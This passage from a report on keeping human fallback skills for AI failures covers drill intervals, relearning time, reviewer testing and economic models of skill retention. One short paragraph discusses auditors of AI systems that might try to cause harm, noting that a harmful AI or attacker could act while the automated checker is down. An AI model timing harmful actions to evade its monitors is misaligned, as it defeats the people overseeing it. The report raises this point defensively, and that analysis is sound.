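Staggering drills prevents an emergency from coming when everyone is out of practice at once. Suppose twelve operators start at 95 percent, decay at the average rate and have a refresher every six months. If they all train on the same day, about 11 can do the task just afterward and fewer than 10 just before the next session. If two train each month, the number stays at about 10.5. The average is the same under both schedules.

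If a three-person crew trains together every six months and every member must succeed, the crew's success rate falls from 77 to 55 percent between drills. Staggering the members' drills two months apart keeps the rate between 63 and 70 percent, which is still too low because staggering can't make up for an interval that is too long. Staggering helps more when one person can direct the others, because someone in the crew has always practiced within the past two months.

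Reactor operators train much more often. Southern Nuclear (2021), a company that runs American nuclear plants, has its operators spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work. A plant with six crews on that cycle could have one crew in training every week, and no crew would go more than five weeks without a session. But each session can cover only a few of the possible faults, so the interval between drills on any one fault is much longer.

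### Warning time against relearning time

A fallback skill needs no regular drills if people will have enough warning to relearn it before they must use it. A company that finds out it must process orders by hand from next week can retrain its staff this week, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has only seconds to take over.

Employers can measure relearning time during a drill. After the first unaided attempt, they keep the person practicing and record how long it takes to reach the criterion. They also have to allow time to find an instructor and wait for equipment. If 40 operators each need two hours on the plant's only simulator, retraining takes 80 hours, or more than three days of continuous use.

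Gan and Gan show how to calculate the margin that people need while they wait for training to take effect. Let $K$ be the capability that the emergency requires, $q$ the share of capability that survives each period, and $L$ the number of periods before new training helps. The capability at the start must be at least

$$\frac{K}{q^{L-1}}$$

Suppose a task requires a capability of 1, people keep 90 percent of their capability each period, and new training starts to help four periods after the failure. People who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To still meet the requirement at that point, they need to start at 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372. Gan and Gan also note that promising to retrain people does not give them this reserve.

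The margin can be smaller if training already under way will finish in time, or if doing the work by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, which is likely in a long outage. A clerk who processes orders manually all day will probably get better at it, so the clerk's skill on the first day matters more than on the fourth. But an outage may provide no practice in making rare decisions, such as whether to shut a reactor down.

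Retraining also has to work without the system that failed. If ransomware locks the network that holds the manuals, the simulator and former operators' phone numbers, relearning takes much longer than it did in the drill. An employer that plans to retrain on the spot should therefore rehearse the retraining.

### What a drill must contain

A drill should include everything people will have to do without the AI, starting with finding out what is wrong. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2015) reports a test of 18 airline pilots on emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practiced the responses many times but had seldom practiced recognizing when to use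 them.

The instructor should therefore give people the symptoms without naming the fault. In a simulator scenario that the Flight Safety Foundation describes, the crew is cruising around bad weather when ice blocks the sensors that measure airspeed. The automatic flight system disconnects and a stall warning sounds briefly. An instructor who began by saying "unreliable airspeed drill" would have removed the hardest part, which is recognizing the fault.

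The faults should also vary from one drill to the next. A Delft thesis, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, describes an experiment in which 21 airline pilots each got half an hour of simulator training. The training was predictable for one group and unpredictable and varied for the other, and the second group was better prepared for a surprise. The groups were small, however, and the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

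Staff can know that drills happen without knowing when the next one is or what it will contain. With FAA approval, airlines can replace a captain's scheduled yearly check on an ordinary flight with unannounced random checks, as long as each captain gets at least one every 24 months. In a hospital, an unannounced drill that involves a real patient needs a second doctor ready to step in, but a drill that uses recorded cases doesn't.

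Switching the AI off means removing all of its help. A doctor who reads a scan without the software's marks still gets help if the software has sorted the urgent cases to the top of the list. Other AI assistants must also be removed, since many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after agreeing not to. But people should keep any job aid they will have in the emergency.

The person should also carry out the task itself, because in the plant experiments hands-on practice worked better than exercises about the procedure. Once someone has scored the first attempt, the rest of the drill can be a lesson.

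For people who check AI's work, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among cases that experts have verified. The score has to count false alarms as well as missed errors, or a reviewer who rejects everything would look perfect. They use a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad, called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{share of errors caught}) - z(\text{share of good cases wrongly flagged})$$

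One reviewer might catch 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of the good cases, for a $d'$ of about 2.5. Another might catch 90 percent but wrongly flag 30 percent, for a $d'$ of 1.8. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling them apart from good cases.

Such tests need many cases. With 100 bad cases and 100 good ones, $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example, which is too large for the test to detect the loss they expect over one period. If reviewers see only ten planted errors a month, their results are useful only when pooled across the group or over many months. The tests also can't show whether reviewers would notice kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

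### People who never did the work by hand

The interval formula doesn't apply to people who haven't learned the skill. If only 40 percent of new hires pass the unaided test, the group is below a 90 percent minimum on the first day, whatever the drill interval. New hires need full training first, including enough unaided cases to meet the criterion on a second test some weeks later.

When newcomers turn out good work with AI, as the junior patent lawyers did, employers can easily overlook that they may never have learned to do it by hand. Colleagues who once did the work by hand may need only a refresher. A single pass rate for the whole staff hides this difference, so employers should calculate the two groups' intervals separately.

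In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) list ways to build the skill during ordinary work. An employer can require a minimum number of cases without AI before giving someone access to AI, or have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes software that tracks what junior staff can do and gives them tasks just beyond it. It also suggests occasionally giving people work that AI would do more efficiently, only to maintain their skills. These ideas are reasonable, but neither paper tests how many such cases a beginner needs.

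### Two models of how much skill to keep

Drills take time, and an employer may see less point in them as the AI improves. Two economic models from 2026 describe how much human skill an organization would keep if it weighed the costs carefully. Neither uses decay rates estimated from real workers, so their results show what follows from the assumptions and don't predict what will happen at a particular company.

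Gan and Gan model an organization that looks for errors, for example in changes to software. It gets independent evidence from an automated checker, its staff's expertise, and basic tests that need no expertise. The checker sometimes fails, often for several periods in a row. Expertise fades by 15 percent per period unless the organization pays for training or lets people do some of the work by hand. The organization knows all this and minimizes the total cost of training, practice and missed errors.

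The table shows what it does with three checkers of increasing quality. The failure begins after the checker has worked for a long time.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

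With the best checker, an extra hour of human practice prevents very few errors on an ordinary day, so the organization stops paying for it. Its staff are then little better than untrained people when the checker fails. This happens even though nobody in the model is careless or shortsighted. Over the long run, the organization with the best checker misses fewer errors in total than the one with the weakest (8.8 percent against 15.0 percent), but it misses more during failures (41.3 percent against 23.0 percent).

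Whether this outcome is bad depends on when errors occur. The model assumes that they are equally common whether or not the checker works. If the same event breaks the checker and causes errors, the organization has kept too little skill. Gan and Gan also apply the framework to people who audit the output of AI systems that might try to cause harm. An attacker who can choose when to act would wait for the checker to fail, when auditors miss 78.5 percent of errors, so the long-run average would understate the risk.

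The obvious remedy is a fixed minimum skill level, such as always being able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, this minimum adds nothing to total costs, because the organization already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it raises total costs by about 15 percent, but they would still be well below those of an organization with the middle checker.

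Besides relying on expertise, an organization can protect itself during a failure by having reviewers flag more cases. In the model, if reviewers accept false alarms on 20 percent of good cases instead of 5 percent, the staff with the best checker catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5 percent. A hospital could similarly send more patients for a second scan while its software is down. Sometimes the organization can stop the work until the checker is back.

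The central result depends on human expertise and the checker being substitutes. If a better checker makes expert judgment more valuable, for instance by finding subtle cases that only an expert can settle, the organization might keep more skill as the checker improves. Gan and Gan acknowledge this and propose comparing how much the checker helps people of different skill levels. That comparison would be worth making before assuming that the table describes a real workplace.

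Singh and colleagues model workers who are less productive than the AI when it works but have to take over when it fails. The firm decides how much of the work to route through each worker. Routing more work through a worker lowers output now but raises that worker's skill in the next period. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

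If workers can't change jobs, the firm wants each to reach a certain level of fallback skill and no more. It involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to that level. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm involves people less. Making the AI more capable doesn't change how much the firm involves them, because how good the AI is when it works doesn't affect what a worker can do when it fails.

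If workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages, the firms also compete by offering jobs that build skill. This competition can shift practice toward the most skilled of the workers below the AI's level, because extra skill is worth the most to them on the job market. Greater AI capability then increases involvement. Greater AI reliability can increase or reduce it, and in one example involvement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. But if workers care little about the skill a job builds, mobility reduces the firm's investment in their skill, because a competitor may get the benefit.

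For a drill planner, the most useful part may be how workers keep their skill in this model. They learn from working with the AI and from the occasions when it fails. If $\gamma$ is the rate at which skill erodes, $\phi$ the rate of learning and $\pi$ the chance that the AI fails, the share of the work that must go through a worker just to keep skill level is

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi + \gamma}$$

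With the rates that Singh and colleagues use in their examples ($\gamma = 0.3$ and $\phi = 0.5$), this share is 63 percent if the AI fails 35 percent of the time and 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. If the AI were nearly perfect, people would have almost no way to maintain their skill except by staying involved in nearly everything. But the model doesn't include drills, which could keep people in practice even when the AI rarely fails, because a simulated failure gives them the same practice as a real one without the damage.

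The model also assumes that anyone at or above the AI's skill level keeps their skill without practice, which conflicts with most research on skill decay. This makes the model a poor guide to how much practice the best workers need.

In a simulation by Park, Kim and Han (*The enrichment paradox*, 2026), doing 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more capability than their baseline. But they fitted the forgetting rate to just one result per field, and one of those results was the disputed drop among the Polish doctors, so 20 percent isn't a sound target.

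Both main models suggest that an employer who considers only average costs will probably let fallback skills fade as the AI becomes more dependable. The employer should therefore set the lowest acceptable pass rate based on the consequences of a failure, before looking at the price of drills.

### Provisional intervals

The intervals in the table are judgments based on the trials, experiments and field studies as well as the formula. They apply to people who have passed full training. An employer with no data of its own should start at the short end of the range and lengthen the interval only after people have passed unannounced tests at the current one.

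| Fallback skill | Provisional interval | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short physical response needed at once, such as CPR or closing a valve by hand | 1 to 3 months | Strongest, with randomized trials, but nearly all of them on CPR |
| Long procedure done from memory, such as a manual start-up | First refresher after 2 to 4 weeks, then every 3 months | Moderate for the fast early loss, weak for the later interval |
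| Long procedure with a good job aid and time to read it | 6 to 12 months | Weak, from a few Army tasks tested after about two months |
| Basic steering or tracking | 6 months | Moderate, from laboratory experiments mostly on beginners |
| Precise manual control in difficult conditions | 1 to 3 months | Weak, from comparisons of pilots who also differed in other ways |
| Diagnosing a fault | 1 to 3 months, with a different fault each time | Weak, with no trial of different intervals |
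| Expert judgment that AI now supports, such as reading scans or reviewing contracts | Some unaided cases every week and a scored test every 3 months | Very weak, with no trial of different amounts of unaided work |
| Joint response by a crew | 3 months, with each member practicing alone first | Weak, from one small experiment on the order of practice and none on intervals |
| Any skill for which people will have days of warning | Yearly rehearsal of the retraining | Moderate that people relearn quickly, none for the yearly interval |
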